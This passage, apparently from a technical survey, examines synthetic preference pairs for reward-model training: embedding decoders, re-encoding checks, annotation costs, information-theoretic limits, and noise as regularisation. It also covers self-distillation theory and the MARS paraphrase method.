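| 0 | 1 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.9996 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At a noise level of 0.01, a search still finds nearly the same documents, but vec2text reproduces little of the original wording. The decoded text might still have roughly the right meaning, and a decoder trained on noisy vectors might do better. LENS also moves points differently than this noise does, since its decoder returns only vectors on a surface of at most 16 dimensions. Still, a small shift can ruin the output of a decoder that works well on real embeddings.

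Other decoders are meant for points that have no source text. Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (*Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models*, 2023) trained a small network, called an adapter, to convert film embeddings into vectors that a language model accepts in place of a token. The language model then described films that don't exist, such as one halfway between *Forrest Gump* and another film. The farther a vector was from real films, the less well its description fitted it. They tested only blends of real embeddings and shifts in chosen directions, not arbitrary points. Kong and colleagues used a similar adapter for blended sentences in inversedMixup, but they had a language model assign the new labels.

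In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied the adapter method to abstracts of clinical trials. They averaged the embeddings of two randomly chosen abstracts, decoded the result into text and paired it with a real abstract. Two medical experts, both members of the research team, mistook the decoded abstract for the real one in 44% of 50 pairs, where random guessing would give about 50%.

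Decoding an embedding can produce plausible text with the wrong details. When Ondov and colleagues decoded the embeddings of real abstracts, 463 patients became 1,000, the drug tropisetron became granisetron, and "daily interruption of sedation" became "daily sedation". An annotator comparing two medical answers could easily change their preference because of such a detail. With a synthetic point, nobody can spot these errors, because there is no original text to compare with the decoded one.

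A decoder also returns text for points that correspond to no sensible text. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that several language models treat the point midway between the token vectors for "apples" and "bananas" as a proper concept, though no human concept corresponds to it. Someone reading the decoder's output for such a point would see an ordinary word or sentence, with no sign that anything was wrong.

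### The re-encoding test

Even without an original text to compare against, a researcher can check the decoded text by embedding it and measuring how far the new embedding lies from the synthetic point. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this measure semantic consistency and introduced it for cases where no true description exists. If the distance is large, the annotator's label applies to a different point from the synthetic one.

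Suppose the two points of a synthetic pair decode to texts whose embeddings lie at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from them. Let $m$ be the true margin of the synthetic pair and $m'$ that of the decoded pair. Under the smoothness condition,

$$|m - m'| \le L\,(d_1 + d_2).$$

The person's choice is therefore guaranteed to hold for the synthetic pair only if it reflects a margin $m'$ larger than $L(d_1 + d_2)$. This is the LENS bound with the decoder's error in place of the shift from the seed, and $L$ is also unknown here.

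In the toy example, suppose a decoder turns S, at $u = 2$, into a pair of texts at $u = 1.2$. The gentle head gives that pair a margin of 1.8 and the steep head gives it 1.4, so both predict that the annotator will choose the long response. If the annotator does, the label barely helps decide between the heads, even though a label at $u = 2$ would have helped. If the label were then attached to S, it would also wrongly count as evidence against the steep head.

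Researchers can fix this by attaching the label to the embeddings of the decoded texts. It is then an ordinary human label, however far those embeddings are from the original synthetic points. Measuring that distance then only shows whether the annotator answered the question the researcher meant to ask.

How large a distance is too large? The seed gives a useful standard, because its text already exists and already has a label. If the decoded text lies farther from the synthetic point than the seed does, the seed is the better stand-in. The average of two embeddings with similarity $s$ has a similarity to each of them of

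$$\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}.$$

For the version of ctELM that the experts judged, the similarity after re-encoding averaged 0.86 for real abstracts and 0.82 for blends. The formula gives 0.82 when $s$ is 0.34, so if two seed abstracts are more alike than that, both lie closer to their average than a decoded abstract with a similarity of 0.82. Ondov and colleagues don't report how alike the seeds were, but clinical trial abstracts share much of their vocabulary and structure, so $s$ is probably above 0.34 for many pairs.

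The test does not measure readability either. A version of vec2text that Ondov and colleagues trained on sections of abstracts also scored 0.82, on real embeddings. Its outputs included the claim that vitamin D deficiency is "a risk factor for developing sun exposure", and its outputs fooled the experts in only one of 50 pairs.

A sentence with a very high similarity score can still contain errors. The one about Nabo Gass scored 0.99 but had the wrong date and town, and an annotator who checks facts would mark it down. Embedding models trained to measure similarity may give little weight to the details that decide a preference.

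Because a LENS embedding combines the prompt and the response, the two points of a preference pair could decode to answers to different questions. A decoder could avoid this by keeping the seed's prompt and writing only the two responses. The re-encoding test should then embed each response with that prompt, so that the distance includes any shift in the prompt that the decoder ignored.

### What a label costs

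Rahtz and colleagues report collecting 700 reward curves in 10 hours, or about 51 seconds each, though they also give a figure of about 90 seconds per curve. At those rates, one annotator would need 100 to 175 hours to label the 7,000 synthetic pairs of an eightfold LENS dataset. Using three annotators per pair, the minimum in HelpSteer3-Preference, would triple the hours. Labeling the pairs would probably take even longer, because each curve covers less than a second of play, while comparing two responses means reading both and perhaps checking facts. LENS made its 7,000 pairs, with labels, in 0.2 hours on one graphics processor, and a trained reward head could score them in even less time.

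Someone also has to build the decoder. Elaasar and Lopes trained theirs on five graphics processors for 32 to 62 hours, depending on the embedding model, or 160 to 310 processor-hours. Training ctELM took about 13 hours on a single, more powerful processor, but it covers only clinical trials. In the apple-collecting experiment, people spent 16 times as long on recordings for the generative model as on the labels. This work is done only once, so it matters less as the number of labels grows.

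Choosing questions carefully can reduce the number of labels people need to provide. The apple-collecting agent stopped improving after roughly 250 curves, so a few hundred well-chosen questions might be enough for some tasks. With preference pairs, a researcher could keep the inherited labels for synthetic pairs close to their seeds and pay annotators to label only the pairs on which several reward heads disagree and whose decoded texts pass the re-encoding test.

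Annotators could instead spend the same hours comparing ordinary responses, which need no decoder and no test. Decoding is worth the extra work only if it leads to better questions. In ReQueST's experiments, hypothetical situations led to better questions when the test situations differed from the training situations. They also did so in the racing game, where the baselines' own driving rarely produced unsafe situations to label. On the digits and the map, they brought no gain when the test and training situations matched. For text, a language model can often write responses of the missing kind directly, so a decoder would be worth using only if it produced useful comparisons that prompting would miss.

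## Do these labels add human information or distil what is already there?

Copied, blended and propagated labels add no human information, because an algorithm computes them from judgements already in the dataset. A teacher reward model adds human information only if it learned from judgements outside the dataset. A person who judges a decoded point adds a new judgement. Synthetic pairs can make a reward model more accurate even without new information, because training on a small dataset leaves some of its information unused.

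### What lies behind each label

| Kind of label | What supplies it | Human judgements behind it | Assumption | Does a person check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited (LENS) | the seed pair's annotator | one, plus those that trained the autoencoder | a small shift keeps the order | no |
| Blended (mixup) | a weighted average | two | labels change linearly between points | no |
| Propagated | a graph of neighbours | all labelled pairs, the closest counting most | nearby pairs share an order | no |
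| Teacher trained on the seeds | a reward head | the seed judgements | the head extrapolates correctly | no |
| Teacher trained on other data | a reward head | the judgements in those data | the same, and both groups of annotators want similar things | no |
| Decoded, then labelled by a language model | the language model | whatever judgements shaped that model | the text matches the point, and the model judges well | at most a few examples |
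| Decoded, then labelled by a person | a new annotator | one new judgement | the text matches the point | yes, but only the text |

Unlike real text, a synthetic point has no human label to check the assigned label against, so the only basis for trusting the assigned label is the assumption in the fourth column.

### Why computation alone adds nothing

Let $H$ stand for what people prefer, $D$ for the labelled dataset and $R$ for random noise that has nothing to do with people. A method computes synthetic pairs $G = f(D, R)$. The mutual information $I(H; D)$ measures how much knowing $D$ reduces the uncertainty about $H$. By the chain rule,

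$$I(H; D, G) = I(H; D) + I(H; G \mid D) = I(H; D).$$

$I(H; G \mid D)$ is zero because anyone who has $D$ could produce $G$ with a random number generator. A reward model trained on $D$ and $G$ therefore cannot contain more information about people's preferences than $D$ does. This is a case of the data processing inequality. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) uses the inequality to explain why synthetic data sometimes help language models and sometimes ruin them.

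Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove a similar result for Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity $\theta$. The probability of seeing both datasets is

$$p(D, G \mid \theta) = p(D \mid \theta)\; p(G \mid D).$$

The second factor does not contain $\theta$, so its logarithm is a constant and the synthetic data contribute zero to the derivative with respect to $\theta$.

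If 7 of 10 annotators prefer the first response, the estimate of 70% has a standard error of about 14.5 percentage points. If someone drew 1,000 votes at random from those ten and treated them as votes from 1,000 new annotators, the calculated standard error would fall to 1.45 points, but the estimate would be no closer to the truth. Statisticians call this resampling the bootstrap, and Dale and colleagues use it as their main example of synthetic data.

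In LENS, $D$ consists of the seed embeddings and their labels. The autoencoder learns from $D$ and the noise is independent, so the result applies however good the autoencoder is, provided its training used no labels beyond those of the 1,000 seeds.

Repeating the process can lose information. Li and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether responses met requirements that it had to infer from the conversation, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. The responses stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them in each round and eventually rejected nearly all. Its criticism was plausible in every round, so someone inspecting a single round could easily have missed the drift.

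### Where new information can enter

Li and colleagues' condition for an outside signal $Q$ to help is $I(H; Q \mid D) > 0$, meaning that $Q$ must contain information about people's preferences that the dataset $D$ does not. They say fixed teacher models can meet this condition, but a head trained on the 1,000 seeds and then frozen does not, because it is computed from $D$. It can still help a student model that has not learned everything in $D$, and it can keep repeated training from drifting.

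A teacher trained on other people's labels adds human information. The text-based rivals of LENS had such a teacher, so their labels reflected many judgements that LENS never had. A teacher can pass on only the human information in its own training data, which may come only partly from humans, as Skywork's did.

A pretrained encoder's embeddings contain information learned from text, including a great deal of human opinion about good and bad writing. Using that information requires labels, as it did for Galatolo and Beloucif's probe. However, it does not explain why LENS beats a head trained on the seeds alone, because both use the same embeddings.

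Unlabelled text, as in semi-supervised reward modelling, adds information about which responses exist, but we can infer preferences from it only under something like the cluster assumption. Synthetic points made from the seeds don't even add information about which responses exist, because $D$ already determines where those points can lie.

The researcher may also add human information. The proof treats the recipe $f$ as fixed in advance, but the researcher may have chosen it because of what they know. Dale and colleagues give the example of rotating training images by 90 degrees, which builds in the knowledge that a picture's orientation does not change what it shows. LENS builds in the assumption that a small move in the latent code does not change which response people prefer. If this assumption is true, it adds real information about preferences that no annotator supplied.

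Tuning also adds information. The LENS ablations covered three ways of sharing layers, three noise levels, five values of $\beta$ and four divergence weights, which makes 180 combinations. If Tao and colleagues chose their settings by gold reward, that choice could pass at most log₂ 180, or about 7.5 bits, from Skywork to the reward head. This is far less information than 1,000 labels can carry, but a few bits can matter a lot when they settle an important choice such as which layers to share.

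According to *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026), anyone enlarging a training set needs a source with complementary information about the target, and representative real data to test whether the added data helped. People often make synthetic data because they are short of real data, so they may lack test data too. LENS doesn't have this problem because HH-RLHF has a human-labelled test set.

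### Noise as a penalty on large weights

A reward model usually learns only part of the information in its dataset. A large head trained on few comparisons tends to overfit, and synthetic pairs can reduce that overfitting without adding any information.

For a linear head, $r(e) = w \cdot e$, the effect of noise has a simple form. Add independent noise with variance $v$ per coordinate to both embeddings of a pair. The new margin is

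$$m' = m + w \cdot (\varepsilon^+ - \varepsilon^-).$$

The added term averages zero and has variance $2v\|w\|^2$, because each of the two noise vectors contributes $v\|w\|^2$. The loss $-\log s(m)$ has the second derivative $s(m)(1-s(m))$. Expanding the loss around $m$, the first-order term averages out and the second-order term remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log s(m')] \approx -\log s(m) + \tfrac12\, s(m)(1-s(m)) \cdot 2v\|w\|^2$$

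$$= -\log s(m) + v\, s(m)(1-s(m))\,\|w\|^2.$$

Training on many noisy copies with the same label is therefore roughly the same as training on the original pair with a penalty on large weights. Such penalties, called regularization, are a standard way to reduce overfitting.

In pair A from the toy example, the two responses differ only in length, $v$, by 2. Heads with weights (0, 1) and (3, 1) both give the pair a margin of 2, so they fit its human label equally well. Adding noise with a variance of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, whose squared weight norm is ten times as large. Training with this noise therefore favours the first head, which ignores the kind of question. This bias comes from the researcher's decision to add noise equally in all directions, and it could be wrong.

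LENS adds its noise to the latent code instead. If $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the matrices of the decoder's slopes at the two codes, a small noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds about

$$\tfrac12 \sigma^2 s(m)(1-s(m)) \left(\|J_+^\top w\|^2 + \|J_-^\top w\|^2\right),$$

where $m$ is now the margin of the decoded pair. The penalty applies only to the directions in which the decoder can move a point, at most 16 for each code. A head with a hidden layer behaves like a linear one over short distances, so the formula also roughly describes the head in LENS.

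In Tao and colleagues' experiments, adding noise directly to the embeddings hardly raised the gold reward. Such noise acts like a general penalty on large weights, so unless it was badly scaled, that kind of penalty explains little of the success of LENS. The information the autoencoder keeps must matter more.

The formula also predicts diminishing returns from extra copies. The synthetic share of the data is 50% at twofold, 75% at fourfold and 88% at eightfold augmentation. If the gain were proportional to that share, twofold augmentation would give 57% of the eightfold gain and fourfold would give 86%. The measured figures were 67% and 94% on TL;DR, and 56% and 66% on HH-RLHF. The match is rough at best, and gold reward need not rise in proportion to a penalty. But sixteenfold augmentation would raise the synthetic share only to 94%, so a large further gain would be evidence against this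 explanation.

### Learning again from one's own predictions

In self-distillation, a model's predictions become the training labels for a new model of the same design. This adds no new information, yet the second model is often more accurate. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains why for regression, where the labels are numbers. In its theory, each model is the smoothest function that fits its labels to within a set error.

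Such a fit breaks the labels into patterns, from smooth to jagged, and shrinks pattern $k$ by the factor

$$\frac{d_k}{c + d_k},$$

where $d_k$ is larger for patterns that the model can represent easily and $c$ sets the strength of the smoothing. Suppose $c$ is 0.1, and two patterns have $d_k$ of 1 and 0.1. One fit keeps 91% of the first pattern and 50% of the second. If $c$ stayed the same, three fits in a row would keep 75% and 12.5%. Each round therefore removes jagged patterns faster than smooth ones. This helps while the jagged patterns are mostly noise, then hurts once the process starts to remove real detail.

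Mobahi and colleagues fitted 11 noisy points from a sine wave and saw both stages within four fits, after which the solution collapsed to zero. The test accuracy of image classifiers likewise rose and then fell over more than ten rounds. Stopping training early did not have the same effect as repeated rounds, even when both gave the same loss on the original labels.

This result is consistent with the gradient argument, by which a model learns nothing from its own soft labels, because self-distillation trains a new model from scratch. A model that continues training on its own predictions already fits them perfectly, but a new model has to fit them under the smoothness requirement, so it smooths them a second time. If the first model fits its labels exactly, its predictions equal the labels and the second round changes nothing.

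This suggests that a head trained on the seeds could usefully label synthetic pairs for training a new head, for one or two rounds. This is an extrapolation, because Mobahi and colleagues' theory covers predictions at the original training points, not synthetic ones.

### When a student can beat its teacher

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which a student corrects its teacher's mistakes. Two examples are neighbours if small changes to each can turn them into the same example. The most important condition, expansion, is that adding all the neighbours of any sufficiently small set of examples from one class produces a set that has at least $c$ times the original's probability or covers the whole class. The other condition, separation, is that only a small fraction $\mu$ of examples can cross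 into another class through a small change.

The student must fit the teacher's labels and also give neighbours the same answer. Around a cluster of wrong labels, expansion guarantees many correctly labelled neighbours. The student cannot agree with both groups and stay consistent, so it sides with the larger one. Wei and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{error}_{\text{teacher}} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

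as long as the teacher is wrong on less than a third of each class and $c$ is above 3. With a teacher error of 10% in each class, $c = 6$ and $\mu = 0$, the student's error is at most 4%. If $\mu$ is 1%, the limit rises to 6.4%.

Preference labels barely meet these conditions. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe was wrong on about 40% of pairs, which is too many. He and colleagues' first Llama3-8B teacher was wrong on 31% of RewardBench. The $c$ in the formula cannot exceed one divided by the teacher's error rate in its worst class. If both classes have the same error rate, that limit is about 3.2 for this teacher, and the theorem could guarantee a student error of 28% at best. The actual error fell to 21% after one round. He and colleagues kept only confident labels and did not require neighbours to agree, so their gain came from a different mechanism than the theorem's.

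Synthetic copies are less useful for correcting annotators' mistakes. Each seed in LENS has its own small cloud of copies, all with the same label. The noise typically moves a latent code by at most 0.4, while two random codes from a standard Gaussian distribution lie about 5.7 apart. If the clouds do not touch, a cloud has no neighbours outside itself and $c$ is 1. When an annotator mislabels a seed, every copy in its cloud repeats the mistake, and there are no correctly labelled neighbours to outvote them.

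Wei and colleagues point out that expansion is a condition on the whole population of real data. It does not normally hold among training examples, which are too far apart. To illustrate this, they searched the full range of images a generator could produce and found correctly classified images close to misclassified ones, although the nearest of 100,000 training images were much farther away. A generator that filled the space between seeds could play a similar role for preferences, but its points would need labels from a source other than the nearest seed.

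### Information that a limited model can use

Mutual information takes no account of how hard it is to read the data. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, yet it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore measure information relative to a family $V$ of predictors:

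$$I_V(X \to Y) = \min_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}[-\log f(Y)] - \min_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}[-\log f(Y \mid X)].$$

The first term is the lowest average loss without seeing $X$, and the second is the lowest with it. If $V$ contains every possible function, the difference is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, processing $X$ can increase the difference, as decryption does, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

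The definition fits reward models closely. Let $X$ be two embeddings in random order, $Y$ the human choice and $V$ a family of reward heads. Then $-\log f$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the best average loss possible without seeing the embeddings is log 2, or 0.693. If the best head in the family has an average loss of 0.60, the embeddings provide 0.093 nats of usable information, or 0.13 bits out of a possible 1 bit.

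In the toy example, a linear head on the two coordinates has no usable information about the labels. More weight on length helps with pair A and hurts equally with pair B, so the lowest average loss is log 2. A new feature computed from the same coordinates, $(3-u)v$, is 4 higher for the preferred response in both pairs, so a linear head using it can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit without any further human judgement. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can hold plenty of information about a label in a form too nonlinear for a linear predictor to use.

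A pretrained encoder creates usable information by turning text into vectors from which a small head can predict preferences. LENS does not create usable information, because at test time the head takes ordinary embeddings that never pass through the autoencoder, and it belongs to the same family of heads as before. The best head in that family is therefore no better than it was, but LENS changes which head training finds. With few labels, the head that fits the sample best can perform much worse than the best head in the family, and the synthetic pairs appear to narrow that gap.

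### Does "distillation" fit?

Mobahi and colleagues describe knowledge distillation as training a student on a teacher's output probabilities in addition to the original labels. Soft teacher labels fit this description exactly, and hard ones fit almost as well, though they discard the teacher's uncertainty. It applies whether or not the teacher learned from other people, so distillation can give the student new human information or only repeat what the seeds contained.

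Propagated labels count as distillation if we treat the graph as a teacher, since it predicts labels from labelled examples. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe and MemReward's network are teachers in the ordinary sense. Labelling decoded sentences with a language model, as in inversedMixup, is also distillation because it transfers the model's knowledge to the classifier.

Inherited labels count as distillation only loosely, because no reward model assigns them. LENS is closer to distillation than plain copying is, because its autoencoder learns from the labels and the reward head then learns from the points the autoencoder produces. The knowledge passes between the two networks through the positions of those points, not through their labels. Mixup has no trained network that could act as a teacher. Having a person judge a decoded text is ordinary data collection.

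### The safest labels teach least

An inherited label is most likely to stay correct after noise is added when the seed margin is large. But the penalty formula contains the factor $s(m)(1-s(m))$, which is largest when the margin is zero. The same factor measures how much information an independent human answer would give about the weights of a linear head. Suppose the head's margins are correct and noise changes each one by a random amount with standard deviation 1.

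| Margin | Chance that noise reverses the order | $s(m)(1-s(m))$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.10 |
| 2.86 | 0.2% | 0.05 |

The average seed margin in the LENS check is 2.86. At that margin, a copied label is almost certainly correct, but the pair has only a fifth of the effect it would have at a margin of zero. Tao and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they pushed the two groups of codes too far apart and the reward model got worse.

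The table assumes one margin per pair, but whether a label still holds depends on how strongly people prefer one response, while how much the head learns from the pair depends on the head's own margin. The best training pairs are those on which people agree but the head scores the responses about equally or in the wrong order. The head's scores alone can't identify these pairs, because a small margin may mean either that the head has more to learn or that the responses are equally good. A stronger teacher or a person could tell the difference. Methods such as ReQueST look for points where the predictions of several heads differ and have a person label them.

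### MARS: more copies of the close calls

Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, choose usefulness over safety. Their method rewrites real responses, so its synthetic pairs have text, but the labels are inherited as in LENS. Before each pass over the data, the current reward model computes the margin $m_i$ of every pair. Pair $i$ then receives a share

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(-\tau |m_i|)}{\sum_j \exp(-\tau |m_j|)}$$

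of a fixed budget of paraphrases, where $\tau$ sets how strongly the method favours small margins. A small language model paraphrases both responses, and every version of the preferred response counts as better than every version of the rejected one. One paraphrase of each gives three new pairs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small reward model, DeBERTa-v3-base, on 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets, using up to 2,000 paraphrases per pass. They compared MARS with spreading the paraphrases evenly and with West-of-N, which does the opposite of MARS by keeping the pairs its teacher is most sure about. On all three datasets, the reward model trained with MARS ranked the most held-out pairs correctly. The researchers then used the reward models to train two small language models and had a third, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compare the results. The table shows the percentage of comparisons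 that MARS won.

| Language model | Dataset | Against even spreading | Against West-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | HH-RLHF | 51 | 52 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 58 | 54 |
| | UltraFeedback | 51 | 55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HH-RLHF | 52 | 62 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 53 | 52 |
| | UltraFeedback | 52 | 54 |

MARS is ahead in all twelve comparisons, but several leads are very small. Distinguishing a 51% win rate from an even split at 95% confidence would take about 9,600 individual judgments, and distinguishing 58% would take about 150. The published win rates don't include the number of judgments or a measure of spread. The comparison with West-of-N also changes both the responses and the source of the labels, since West-of-N uses new responses with teacher labels while MARS uses paraphrases with inherited labels.

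MARS may have only a small lead over even spreading because it also spread its paraphrases almost evenly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.1, so a pair with a margin of 0 gets only $e^{0.286}$, or 1.33, times as many paraphrases as a pair with a margin of 2.86. If half the pairs had each margin, they would get 2.3 and 1.7 paraphrases on average, which both round to 2. The split would be clearly uneven only if the margins were much larger. The formula also uses the size of the margin without its sign, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a large margin gets as few paraphrases as one it ranks correctly by the same margin.

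Bhattacharjee and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the average curvature of the loss, which for a linear head is the average of $s(m)(1-s(m))\,\psi\psi^\top$, where $\psi$ is the difference between the two embeddings. Suppose every human pair has a margin of at least $a$, every synthetic pair has one of at most $b$, and the synthetic pairs vary at least $\beta$ times as much as the human ones in every direction. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is human, the curvature grows by a factor of at least

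$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\beta\,\frac{s(b)(1-s(b))}{s(a)(1-s(a))}.$$

With $a = 2.86$, $b = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and human data making up a quarter of the total, the factor is about 3.7. The first condition fits poorly with the method, which gets its low-margin pairs by paraphrasing low-margin human pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that it is a simplification.

Higher curvature can make training more stable, and the paper also describes it as more information. But swapping a pair's label changes $m$ to $-m$ and $\psi$ to $-\psi$, which leaves the curvature unchanged, so the theorem would still hold if every synthetic label were wrong. Curvature measures information only when each label is an independent judgment, and a paraphrased pair reuses the annotator's judgment of the original pair. That judgment is least reliable when the two responses were close, because one may have been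 preferred for wording that the paraphrase removes. Having a second annotator label the same pairs would provide the independent judgments that the formula assumes.
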